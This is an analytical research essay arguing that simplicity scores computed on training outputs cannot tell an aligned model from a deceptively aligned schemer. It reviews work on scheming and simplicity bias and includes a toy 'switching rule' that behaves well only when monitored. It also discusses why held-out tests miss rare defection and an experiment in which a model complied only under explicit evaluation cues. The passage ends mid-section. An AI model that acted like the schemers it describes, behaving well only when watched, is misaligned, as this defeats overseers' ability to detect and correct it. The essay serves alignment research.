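# Why complexity measured on training outputs cannot separate aligned from deceptively aligned models

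## Aligned models, deceptively aligned models and measures of simplicity

Deceptive alignment is a hypothesised failure in which an AI model behaves well during training as a means to pursuing a different goal later. The worry is that training could produce such a goal by accident and that the resulting model would look just like a success. Researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, and many of their arguments depend on simplicity. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, so training should more often produce whichever kind of model, aligned or deceptively aligned, is simpler. But if a deceptively aligned model gives the same outputs as an aligned one on every training input, any complexity measure that uses only those outputs gives both the same score, and a preference for low scores cannot favour either.

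A neural network turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The numbers that determine this arithmetic are called weights, and a large network has billions or more. Training starts from random weights. The network produces outputs on example inputs, and a person or an automatic process scores those outputs, regardless of why the network produced them. An algorithm called stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the scores. The training inputs and their frequencies make up the *training distribution*, and an input outside it is *off-distribution*.

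### Saints, sycophants and schemers

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) gives the standard illustration. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only a work trial and no references. Some applicants (saints) want to look after the child's interests. Others (sycophants) want to please the child or satisfy the letter of the instructions, regardless of the long-term consequences. Still others (schemers) want control of the company to pursue their own plans. All of them can do well in the trial, and an eight-year-old would struggle to design a harder one.

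The saint corresponds to an *aligned model*, which does what its developers intend because that is its goal. The sycophant and the schemer are both, roughly, *training-gaming models*, which behave well in training because they aim to score well there. The sycophant wants a high score for its own sake. The term *deceptively aligned model* covers only the schemer, which wants a high score as a means to a goal it expects to pursue later.

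Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on how likely schemers are, distinguishes schemers from other models that game their training. To game its training, a model must understand the process that trains it and aim at some part of that process. Similarly, an employee might seek good performance reviews because he loves getting them, or because he wants a raise and eventually a nicer house. Only the second motive resembles a schemer's. A model that sought high scores so that its designers would get raises would also be gaming its training as a means to something else, but Carlsmith reserves the word "schemer" for models that do it to gain power for themselves or other AIs.

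A model can also score well while pursuing the wrong goal and having no concept of training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to play a video game where the gold coin always lay at the edge of the screen. The agent learned to go right rather than to seek the coin, so it was misaligned but not deceptive.

Cotra illustrates how a schemer could arise with a hypothetical model trained to design drugs. Early in training, a better understanding of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, and SGD happens to find a model whose goal is to understand physics and chemistry. As the model grows more capable, it works out that it is in training, that the developers wanted something else from it, and that they would use further training to change its goal if they noticed. From then on it does whatever a saint would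 do, even passing up chances to learn more physics, so that SGD does not change its goal. It stops behaving this way when it judges that people can no longer correct it.

Carlsmith avoids the phrase "deceptive alignment", partly because people use it for several kinds of deception, and partly because a schemer need not behave well in training. If the scoring is faulty, the best-scoring output may be manipulative. A schemer could give that output, while an aligned model would presumably decline to, so the two would visibly differ. They are therefore hardest to tell apart if we assume that the best-scoring behaviour in training is also the behaviour the developers intended.

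All of these definitions refer to what a model aims at, and some researchers doubt that this is a well-defined fact about a network. Carlsmith explicitly assumes goal-directedness. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject it in the form that the scheming story seems to need. In their view, a network learns a collection of habits that different contexts activate, and describing its goal is a way to summarise the resulting behaviour.

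### Inductive bias

Hubinger describes the schemer and the saint as "behaviorally indistinguishable during training". This is because the schemer's strategy is to produce the outputs that a saint would produce, not because the test is badly designed. If the schemer produces a different output and the scoring detects it, SGD changes the model. Continuing to train the model after release doesn't help much either. Hubinger proposes that training should include the entire period before the model has an opportunity to do something catastrophic that feedback could not correct in time, and the two models behave alike until then.

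When several models fit the training data equally well, *inductive bias* determines which one training produces. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) defines inductive bias as the assumptions a learning algorithm makes in order to generalise beyond its training data. Every learner needs one, since a perfect fit to the training inputs still allows arbitrary behaviour on unseen inputs, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) stresses. Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such pairs, and the number of input-output tables that agree with all 992 examples is more than 430 million digits long. Almost every one of those tables gets nearly all the other sums wrong. Networks nonetheless learn to add numbers they have not seen, so their inductive bias must strongly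 favour functions that generalise. *Simplicity bias* is the part of inductive bias that favours simple functions among those that fit.

Hubinger's example of inductive bias has the same structure as the problem of deception. A classifier is trained on images of two classes. Every member of one class is blue and has one shape, and every member of the other is red and has another shape. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape both score perfectly. When the classifier is tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped, the two rules disagree on every image, and Hubinger reports that the network classifies by colour. Cotra, who tells a version of the story with made-up objects called thneebs, attributes this to starting assumptions that differ from a person's, rather than to an error. Cotra adds that once SGD has found a colour rule with perfect accuracy, there is little pressure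 towards a shape rule, but that it is not really known why colour is easier to find.

The analogy fails in one respect, because a schemer might recognise that it is being tested and pass. A colour rule cannot do this, so an experimenter can test for it at any time by swapping the colours.

An inductive bias might depend only on the properties of finished models, or also on the route training takes to reach them. Under low *path dependence*, similar training runs end in essentially the same solution whatever happened early on, so one can predict the result by finding the simplest model that fits the training data. Under high path dependence, the final model depends on what the network learned first and which small steps improved its score from there. Hubinger cites evidence for both. Copies of the language model BERT that researchers had fine-tuned on identical data sometimes generalised quite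 differently, which looks like high path dependence, while small networks on arithmetic tasks can perform poorly for a long time and then converge on exactly the right algorithm. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, which must hold at least approximately for an argument that compares only the simplicity of finished models.

### Function, algorithm and weights

The claim that one model is simpler than another can refer to the models' functions, algorithms or weights. The *function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how the model computes it. A network with seven binary inputs and one binary output has 128 possible inputs, so its function can be written as a column of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ such columns. The *algorithm* is the procedure that produces the outputs. For example, one can sum the whole numbers from 1 to 100 by adding them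 one at a time, or by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. The *weights* are the numbers that make a network carry out the algorithm.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but does not change any output.

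One of these objects can be simple while another is complex. For example, a program that performs a long calculation, multiplies the result by zero and prints the answer has a long algorithm but a very simple function, because it always prints zero.

The *restriction* of a function to the training inputs is the same function considered only on those inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. The saint and the schemer would be an example. They have the same restriction to the training inputs but use different algorithms, and their full functions also differ if there is any input on which the schemer would act on its own goal.

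In *Simplicity arguments*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith complains that discussions of scheming are often vague about which sort of simplicity they mean, and he distinguishes several. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to write out the network's algorithm in a programming language. "Parameter simplicity" depends on how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm. In another sense, which Carlsmith calls trivial, "simpler" only means "more probable beforehand". If any of a thousand townspeople may be the murderer, "a man did it" is simpler in this sense than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it". An argument that training favours simple models is empty if "simple" means only this. Belrose and Pope make much the same complaint about short descriptions in a language designed to give likely hypotheses short names.

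### Four measures of complexity

The most general measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. For a programming language $U$,

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program prints them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The value depends on the language. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other if one puts a translator in front of the program, so $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ differ by at most a constant $c$ that does not depend on $x$. People often ignore the constant for that reason. Carlsmith is unsure that they may do so here, and the doubt seems fair: when the question is which of two particular models is simpler, a gap of less than $2c$ in one language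 can reverse in another.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, meaning that no program returns the right value for every string. Experimenters therefore use substitute measures, and a single function is enough to compare them. For example, the seven-input network might output 1 for inputs ending in 0 and 0 for inputs ending in 1. With the inputs listed in numerical order, its outputs are then 101010 and so on to the end.

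*Lempel-Ziv complexity* comes from a method of file compression. It reads the string from one end, cuts it into words by starting a new word whenever the text stops being a copy of something earlier, and counts the words. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the count over both reading directions and multiply by $\log_2 n$, where $n$ is the length of the string. The alternating column needs three words (a 1, a 0, and one long copy), so it scores $7 \times 3 = 21$. A constant column scores 7 by definition, and a typical random column scores well over 100.

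*Label entropy* depends only on the proportions of the outputs. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of zeros and ones, it equals $-p_0\log_2 p_0 - p_1\log_2 p_1$. The alternating column is half ones, so it has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, the same as a random shuffle of its digits.

*Average sensitivity* is the fraction of single-digit changes, across all inputs, that change the output. For the alternating column, only the last of the seven digits matters, so the value is 1/7. A very short program can compute whether the number of ones in the input is odd, but this function has the highest possible average sensitivity, 1, because changing any digit changes the output.

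The measures can rank the same function very differently. The alternating column has the highest possible entropy but a Lempel-Ziv complexity near the minimum. Lempel-Ziv misses some regularities too, since it rates the digits of π as complex although a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that their measures correlate across the functions small networks produce, but they left open which measure best captures the regularities of the real world.

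These scores are all computed from a table of outputs on a stated set of inputs. We call such a score an *output-based measure*. Even Kolmogorov complexity is output-based when applied to a function's outputs, because the shortest program for a table need not be the program that the network runs. A network that computes its outputs indirectly therefore gets no higher score than one that computes the same outputs directly.

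### Simplicity as an argument for deception and against it

Hubinger thinks deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. He argues this partly from the length of the model's algorithm, saying that almost any goal can motivate a schemer, so training can select a very simple one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues raise a related worry that doesn't depend on deception. They describe conditions under which a learner could select a simple misaligned solution over a complex aligned one, even when the aligned one fits the data better.

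Others think simplicity bias makes deceptive alignment less likely. Belrose wrote in an online discussion that the simplicity prior "seems like good news for alignment", where "simple" means roughly that outputs change little as inputs change. Belrose and Pope later argued that a schemer has to switch its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues that it could now escape, and that networks are biased against such functions. They conclude that the probability of scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith, who gives the simplicity arguments little independent weight, puts it at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and was trained with standard methods.

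These are very different numbers, but the two uses of simplicity do not contradict each other as stated. Hubinger's claim is about the length of an algorithm, while Belrose and Pope's is about a function. Their claim has force only if it covers the inputs on which the schemer would switch behavior, and those inputs do not appear in training. A schemer could in principle have shorter code but a more jagged function than an aligned model.

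The dispute was still going in May 2026, when *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compared it to Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is drawn. The post criticizes arguments that count possible goals, but a preference for simplicity is also ambiguous until someone specifies whether it applies to functions, algorithms or weights, and over which inputs.

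## Why the two models tie on every measure of training outputs

A preference for simplicity could apply to functions and count only the inputs that occur in training. In that case it cannot separate an aligned model from a schemer that gives the same outputs there, and the proof takes one line. Let $T$ be the set of training inputs, $f$ the aligned model's function and $g$ the schemer's. Write $f|_T$ and $g|_T$ for their restrictions to $T$. An output-based measure on $T$ is a rule $C$ that assigns a number to each restriction. Then

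$$f(x)=g(x)\ \text{for every } x\in T \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C(f|_T)=C(g|_T),$$

because $f|_T$ and $g|_T$ are the same table of outputs, and $C$ assigns one number to each table.

The proof requires only that $C$ be determined by the table of training outputs. The two models therefore tie even if $C$ is uncomputable (like Kolmogorov complexity), gives common inputs more weight than rare ones, or combines several other scores.

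"Output" has to cover everything the measure uses. Many networks produce a probability for each possible answer. If one network assigns the right answer a probability of 90% and another assigns it 60%, both pick the same answer, but a measure that uses the probabilities can separate them. For a model that samples its answers, $f(x)$ is the whole distribution over answers.

The result also covers models that act over many steps, where each output affects the next input. Given the same first input, the two models produce the same first output, so they receive the same second input, and so on. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) extends the point to whole histories of interaction. It calls two hypotheses about a model's aims behaviourally equivalent under a testing procedure if they give the same probability to everything the tester could record. No decision rule that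 uses only those records can then tell the hypotheses apart.

All of this assumes that the schemer's training outputs really do match the aligned model's, which some researchers doubt.

### Inferences that the tie blocks

This result is close to trivial, but it is worth stating because simplicity arguments often seem to get their conclusion from the training data. A typical argument is that networks find the simplest fit to their data and the intended behaviour is the simplest fit, so training produces the intended behaviour. But all functions that fit the data perfectly have the same outputs on it, so "simplest fit" can't mean the function whose outputs on the data are simplest. It has to mean the function that is simplest in some other respect, and anyone making the argument needs to specify which.

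The tie doesn't rule out simplicity bias, which is a preference for simpler functions among those that fit every training example. The forum post *a brief note on simplicity bias* calls these functions interpolants. Since all interpolants have the same training outputs, any difference in their simplicity must come from something else, such as their outputs on other inputs.

The same point follows from Bayes' rule, which Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, use to analyse which function training finds. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a network with randomly chosen weights computes $f$, and let $S$ be the training data. The likelihood $P(S\mid f)$ is 1 if $f$ matches every training label and 0 otherwise. For two functions that both match,

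$$\frac{P(f\mid S)}{P(g\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S\mid g)\,P(g)}=\frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

Since $f$ and $g$ produce the same training outputs, their likelihoods cancel, leaving only the ratio of their priors, $P(f)/P(g)$. If $P$ depended only on the complexity of training outputs, this ratio would be 1 as well. Anyone who thinks that training favours $f$ over $g$ therefore has to find a reason in the prior that doesn't depend on the training outputs.

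When discussing schemers, Carlsmith cites related work by Mingard as possible evidence that SGD favours simple functions even before it starts to optimise for reward, though he says he hasn't investigated this in depth. A conclusion about schemers would also require showing that a schemer's function is simpler or more complex than an aligned model's on inputs where the two differ, but Carlsmith turns instead to the simplicity of algorithms.

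*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a more optimistic use of the same evidence. Developers might hope that human feedback, though imperfect, is close enough to the intended behaviour that the simplest way for a model to fit the feedback is to adopt that behaviour. The paper cites earlier experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. This is a reasonable use of simplicity, because a model that copies a mistake and a model that corrects it give different outputs in training. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a schemer that makes the same corrections as an aligned model. Harris and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they expect the hope to fail even for some visible errors. For example, a model might learn to tell users what they want to hear, because that is a simple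 rule that fits a lot of feedback.

The forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?* applies simplicity bias to an input that is not in the training data. In its example, a future voice assistant is asked to "tell me a story". It could copy a story from the internet or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. Both actions are compatible with the training data, but the post predicts that the network will strongly favour copying because the instructions for it are shorter. The tie on training outputs doesn't refute this prediction, since the two functions differ on the new request. But the request is the same length whichever action follows, so the prediction depends on how complex the two responses are, which the post acknowledges is hard to make precise.

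A tie on these scores also does not mean that the two models are equally probable. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape tie on every measure of their training outputs, yet networks reliably learn colour. SGD computes how the outputs would change if each weight changed slightly, and this information isn't in the table of outputs. So training may well strongly favour an aligned model over a schemer, or the reverse, but nobody can discover this by scoring the table.

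### An example with three bits

A network with three binary inputs is enough to show where differences in complexity come from. Let $o$ be 1 if someone is monitoring the network and 0 if not, and let $a$ and $b$ be two facts about the task. The developers want the output to equal $a$. Training only uses inputs with $o=1$. Consider three rules that the network might learn:

- The *plain rule* outputs $a$.
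- The *switching rule* outputs $a$ if $o$ is 1, and $b$ otherwise.
- The *idling rule* outputs "$a$ and $o$", which is $a$ under monitoring and 0 the rest of the time.

The plain rule represents the aligned model, and the switching rule represents a schemer that pursues its own goal once nobody is watching. On the four training inputs, where $ab$ is 00, 01, 10 and 11 in turn, all three rules output 0011, so they tie on any measure computed from that string. Its label entropy is 1 bit, Lempel-Ziv splits it into three words, and the shortest expression for it is $a$.

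Now list all eight inputs in numerical order as $oab$, so that the four unmonitored inputs come first.

| Rule | Outputs on all eight inputs | Average sensitivity | Label entropy (bits) | Lempel-Ziv words | Operations in the shortest expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: $a$ | 00110011 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Switching: $a$ if $o$, else $b$ | 01010011 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Idling: $a$ and $o$ | 00000011 | 1/3 | 0.81 | 3 | 1 |

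To check the sensitivities, take the digits one at a time. Under the plain rule, changing $a$ always changes the output and changing $o$ or $b$ never does, so one change in three matters. Under the switching rule, $a$ matters on the half of the inputs where $o=1$, $b$ matters on the other half, and $o$ matters whenever $a$ and $b$ differ, which is again half. The average over the three digits is 1/2. Under the idling rule, $a$ matters when $o=1$ and $o$ matters when $a=1$, which gives 1/3. (Some authors count the digits that matter instead of taking the fraction. Their figures would be 1, 1.5 and 1.)

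Each Lempel-Ziv count is the number of pieces into which the 1976 version of the method cuts the string: 0·01·10·011 for the plain rule, 0·1·0100·11 for the switching rule and 0·000001·1 for the idling rule. The idling rule's entropy is below 1 because only two of its eight outputs are ones.

The last four digits of every string are the same, so each difference in the table comes from the four outputs not used in training. The ranking also depends on the measure. Label entropy and Lempel-Ziv both rank the idling rule as simplest and score the plain and switching rules equally. Average sensitivity is the same for the plain and idling rules. The number of operations, the closest measure in the table to program length, is lowest for the plain rule. (The switching rule's four operations are those in "($a$ and $o$) or ($b$ and not $o$)".) That result depends on the language, since one with a single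 symbol for "$a$ and $o$" would make the idling rule as short as the plain one.

The order in which the inputs are listed also affects the score. Valle Pérez and colleagues note that this order is not a feature of the function, but expect its effect to be negligible as long as the order is itself simple. For strings of eight digits, the effect is large. With the inputs listed as $oab$, their two-directional Lempel-Ziv score is 12 for the plain rule, 12 for the switching rule and 9 for the idling rule. Listing the same inputs as $abo$, so that $o$ changes fastest, gives scores of 9, 12 and 10.5, which makes the plain rule the simplest instead of the idling rule. The effect should be smaller for longer strings.

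Sixteen functions output 0011 on the training inputs, one for each way of filling in the other four outputs. A preference that depended only on the training outputs would rank all 16 equally.

The example gives the network the value of $o$, whereas a real schemer would have to infer from indirect evidence whether anyone was monitoring it. This difference could matter a lot, because the machinery for that inference might make the schemer's program longer, but an aligned model might well contain similar machinery for other purposes.

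### Outputs that nearly agree

If the training outputs differ slightly, so can the scores, and for Kolmogorov complexity there is a good bound on how much. Suppose that there are $N$ training inputs with binary outputs, and that the two models disagree on a fraction $e$ of them, where $e$ is at most one half. Take the shortest program that prints the aligned model's outputs. To print the schemer's outputs instead, it is enough to add a list of the places where the digit should change. There are at most $2^{N\cdot H(e)}$ ways to choose $eN$ places out of $N$, so the list needs at most $N\cdot H(e)$ bits. Here $H(e)$, the binary entropy function, is the label entropy of a string in which a share $e$ of the digits are ones. One can also start from the schemer's outputs and correct them into the aligned model's. Hence

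$$\bigl|K(f|_T)-K(g|_T)\bigr|\;\le\;N\cdot H(e)+O(\log N).$$

The logarithmic term pays for stating how many places differ and for marking where the list ends and the original program begins.

*Maximal Kolmogorov Complexity in a Hamming Ball* (2026) gives a general bound on the complexity of a string after at most $r$ of its digits are changed. If the original string has complexity $k$ and $V(r)$ strings can be reached this way, none of them has complexity above $k+\log_2 V(r)$, up to a logarithmic error. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) shows that $\log_2 V(r)$ is about $n\cdot H(r/n)$ for strings of length $n$, the same expression as above. The 2026 paper also shows that some strings reach the limit. If the original string is very simple, at least one of the $V(r)$ strings always comes close to the limit, for example one with changes at random places.

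With a million training inputs and a single disagreement, identifying the input where the models disagree takes about 20 bits, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. (The formula gives 21.4 bits because it slightly overestimates.) With a thousand disagreements, the models' complexities can differ by up to about 11,400 bits, and with ten thousand, or 1% of the inputs, by up to about 81,000. By comparison, describing an arbitrary string of a million binary outputs can take about a million bits. For models with longer outputs, the description must also include the replacement text, so a language model that gives a different page-long answer to just one question could add thousands of bits.

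Whether a gap of 20 bits matters depends on how the score is used. Mingard and colleagues argue for a bias in which each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the probability of a function. Under a rule like that, 20 bits changes the probability by a factor of about a million, so the approximate result is much weaker than the exact one for anyone who converts complexity into probability. The bound also doesn't determine which model would benefit. If the intended outputs follow a simple pattern, an occasional slip will usually make the schemer's table more complex, but a slip could also remove an irregularity that the developers wanted. If the scoring picks up the slip, training acts on the error directly, which is probably more important than its effect on complexity.

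Other measures have their own bounds. Label entropy can differ by at most $H(e)$, which is about 0.00002 bits for one disagreement in a million. If the set contains every possible binary input, average sensitivity can differ by at most $2e$, because changing one output affects only the comparisons between that input and its neighbours. Lempel-Ziv scores need not obey the bound for Kolmogorov complexity, because the method copies earlier pieces of the string and cannot express "the old string with one digit changed". A single change can therefore break up several long copies.

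### What each measure needs

Whether the two models must tie on a measure depends on which inputs it covers. They always tie on Lempel-Ziv complexity when it is computed on the training outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues compute it on a network's outputs for all 128 possible combinations of seven binary inputs, so a deceptively aligned model that behaves differently from the aligned one on any of them can get a different score.

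| What the measure needs | Examples | Do the two models tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on training inputs | Training error; label entropy, Lempel-Ziv or Kolmogorov complexity of the training outputs | Always |
| Outputs at slightly changed training inputs | Sensitivity; critical sample ratio | Only while the changed inputs stay within training |
| Outputs on a wider set of inputs | Lempel-Ziv complexity over all possible inputs; frequency | Only if the models also agree on the wider set |
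| Weights, activations or running time | Length of the network's algorithm; number of weights used; computation per answer | Not in general |

Measures based on changed inputs are easy to mistake for measures of training outputs, because an experimenter may report them "on the training data". The *critical sample ratio*, for example, is the share of inputs that have a nearby input with a different output, and the nearby input need not be a training input. In the three-bit network, changing only $a$ or $b$ in any of the four training inputs gives another training input, and all three rules have a sensitivity of 1/2. If $o$ may change as well, the plain rule scores 1/3 and the other two rules score 1/2. The measure then favours the plain rule, but only because it uses the network's outputs when nobody is monitoring it.

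For a real network, the size of the input changes matters. In a small student experiment, *Assessing Simplification Levels in Neural Networks*, Guan (2024) trained networks on images of handwritten digits in seven configurations. Six reached an accuracy of about 97%, and their outputs compressed to nearly the same length, as expected of networks that agree on most labels. Their sensitivity differed depending on their activation function, so sensitivity can separate networks that compression cannot. But Guan changed the images by only about one part in 100,000. A change that small would not turn a monitored situation into an unmonitored one, so a schemer would presumably go on behaving well.

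A wider set of inputs can include those on which the two models differ, if someone knows which they are. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, 2024) studies networks with random weights by measuring frequency, roughly how rapidly the outputs vary as the input changes. These networks are untrained, so the measure isn't tied to a training set. But a language model's possible inputs are all the texts that fit into it. Nobody can list the outputs on all of these, so an experimenter has to choose a sample, and two models that differ only on rare inputs will tie on most samples.

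The two models need not tie on measures of their internals, such as the length of their algorithms, even if they agree on every possible input. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* also considers speed, the amount of computation that the algorithm needs to produce an answer. A schemer that reasons its way to the intended answer could have shorter code than an aligned model and still need more computation. In practice, the size of a network usually puts a hard limit on its computation, so speed may act more as a cap than as a preference. *Parameter volume*, the share of weight settings that produce a given behaviour, also cannot be calculated from a table of outputs alone.

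### Why held-out data does not break the tie

Machine-learning researchers routinely test a model on *held-out data*, examples collected in the same way as the training data but not used in training. This is a good way to catch a model that has memorised its examples or learned a rule that only works on them. In the three-bit network, suppose that training uses only the monitored inputs with $ab$ equal to 00, 01 and 10, and that the developers hold out 11. The rule "$a$ and not $b$" fits the three training examples but fails the test, because it outputs 0 on the held-out input, where the right answer is 1. The plain, switching and idling rules all output 1 and pass, because the held-out input is also monitored.

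The schemer considered here behaves well wherever the situation looks like training, and held-out data are designed to look like training data. If it agrees with the aligned model on every input that the training distribution can produce, the two also agree on every held-out sample from that distribution, however large. The proof of the tie therefore still applies when the held-out inputs are added to $T$. Mingard and colleagues define a function by its outputs on the training and test inputs together, and draw both sets from the same distribution. Under that definition, an aligned model and a schemer that agree on all those inputs are the same function, and $P(f)$ adds up the weight settings that produce either model.

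Held-out data can help when the two models sometimes disagree, but it helps less the rarer the disagreements are. Suppose the schemer's output differs from the aligned model's on a share $\delta$ of the training distribution. The chance that a fresh sample of $n$ inputs contains at least one such input is $1-(1-\delta)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, a tester needs about $3/\delta$ inputs. If the models disagree once in a billion inputs, a held-out set of a million has about a 0.1% chance of containing a disagreement. The tester also has to recognise the odd output as a sign of something worse than an ordinary mistake.

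Learning theory has the same limit. Its standard framework, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, concerns how many examples a learner needs to have, with high probability, low error on further examples. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) notes that this framework assumes a fixed scoring method and a fixed distribution of examples. A guarantee of low error on that distribution holds equally for the aligned model and the schemer. The paper proposes a generalisation, Aligned-PAC, in which the learner sees several proxies for what the developers want, each with its own distribution of examples, scoring method and threshold for acceptable performance. The question is then how many proxies the learner must see before it does well on the others in the same family.

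Testing on held-out proxies is more relevant, since a held-out proxy can contain situations unlike any in training. But the guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the proxies the learner has seen to the ones it hasn't. If the deceptively aligned model behaves like the aligned model on every proxy in the family, the two models also tie on the family.

Testing can break the tie only with an input on which the two models behave differently. As a small example, Santos-Grueiro trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B to comply when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation. The model complied perfectly when those signs were present, but behaved differently when the prompt conveyed the same intent implicitly. No number of held-out prompts with the explicit signs would have revealed this difference, but rewording the prompts did. The model was easy to catch because its behaviour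 depended on specific wording. A schemer that understood what an evaluation was might recognise the reworded prompts as evaluations too.

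## What experiments on simplicity bias have measured

The best reason to think that simplicity bias influences which goals a network learns is that a goal has to make a difference to behaviour on some input. If an aligned model and a schemer would act differently on some input, the functions they compute over all inputs differ, and one is probably simpler. Experiments on small networks suggest that random weights produce simple functions vastly more often than complex ones, and that SGD mostly finds the same functions that random weights tend to produce. If this is also true of large models, training should strongly favour whichever model has the simpler function.

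This argument is about full functions, so equal complexity on training outputs doesn't refute it. But whether the experiments support it depends on which inputs the experimenters used to measure complexity.

### Random networks with seven inputs

Much of the evidence goes back to Valle Pérez and colleagues, who studied a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one binary output. They first drew all the weights at random, without any training, and recorded the network's outputs on all 128 possible inputs. They repeated this up to ten billion times to see which functions came up most often.

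Some functions came up again and again in the ten billion draws. If all $2^{128}$ functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3\times10^{-39}$, and the same function would almost certainly never have come up twice. A formula with no adjustable parameters fitted the results well. It gives the $r$-th most common function a probability of about 1.1% divided by $r$. Extrapolated to all functions, the formula gives probabilities spanning about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the distribution of the weights made very little difference.

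All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, computed on the full set of 128 outputs. A function's probability fell as its smallest Boolean expression got longer and as its outputs became more sensitive to changes in the input.

The researchers then trained the network on target functions of varying complexity. Its error on unseen inputs rose with the complexity of the target, and on truly random targets it did no better than guessing. To test whether this reflected only a preference for outputs that are nearly all zeros or nearly all ones, they used targets with exactly as many ones as zeros, and the error still rose with Lempel-Ziv complexity.

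*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the bias exists in the simplest kind of network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each of its $n$ input bits by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold, which here is zero. Suppose the weights are random, and each is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the sizes and signs of the others. Then the number of the $2^n$ possible inputs that the perceptron maps to 1 is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $2^n-1$. This is because, for any given sizes of the weights, the $2^n$ possible sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different number of ones.

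With seven inputs, each number of ones therefore has a probability of 1/128. Only one function has no ones, so it gets the whole 1/128, while the seven functions with a single one share 1/128. Far more functions have about 64 ones, so each of those is much less probable on average. The bias is towards low label entropy, measured over every possible input, and the paper proves that it gets stronger as one adds layers to a very wide network.

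### Whether the probability bound is empty

Valle Pérez and colleagues explain their results with a general bound from information theory,

$$P(f)\;\le\;2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}.$$

As before, $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights give $f$. $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. Each extra unit of complexity therefore lowers the upper bound on $P(f)$ by a constant factor.

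The bound is only an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from being common but doesn't guarantee that simple ones are. For example, "copy the input" is a very short program, but a standard network trained to copy binary numbers using only odd ones tends to fail on even ones, because the last digit of the output was 1 in every training example.

Carlsmith worries in a footnote that the theorem behind such bounds (the Levin bound) is "fairly vacuous", though he says he hasn't investigated it. The worry is easiest to see from the proof. Take any procedure that generates functions at random, and give the common functions short codewords and the rare ones long codewords. A function with probability $P(f)$ then needs a codeword of about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits. A program that contains a description of the procedure, followed by the codeword, can print the function. Hence

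$$K(f)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{P(f)}+c,\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(f)\;\le\;2^{-K(f)+c},$$

where $c$ is roughly the length of the description.

The proof does not depend on any property of neural networks. It also holds for a procedure that picks all $2^{128}$ functions with equal probability, which has no bias. Because of the constant, the exact theorem permits any probabilities for the seven-input network. The network's output column is 128 bits, the size of 16 characters of text, and a program that builds and evaluates the network is almost certainly longer than that. The theorem constrains larger networks more, because each extra input doubles the length of the column but barely lengthens the program.

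Mingard and colleagues concede much of this in their 2019 paper. They note that the rigorous result holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. They also note that nobody fully understands why computable substitutes work so well, and that the bound doesn't explain why networks are biased.

The experiments are stronger evidence of a simplicity bias than the theorem is. Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to networks, so random networks could have produced complex columns as often as simple ones. Carlsmith also finds the Lempel-Ziv results more substantive than the theorem. This seems right to me, because the measured bias is a real fact about these networks and the theorem adds little to it.

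### Networks with a weaker bias

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their 2023 paper, varied the strength of simplicity bias to see how it affects generalisation. A correlation between simplicity and probability doesn't prove that the bias makes networks generalise, since some other property might be responsible. The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh neurons. With tanh neurons, the bias weakens as the initial weights become more spread out, so the experiment compared spreads from 1 to 8.

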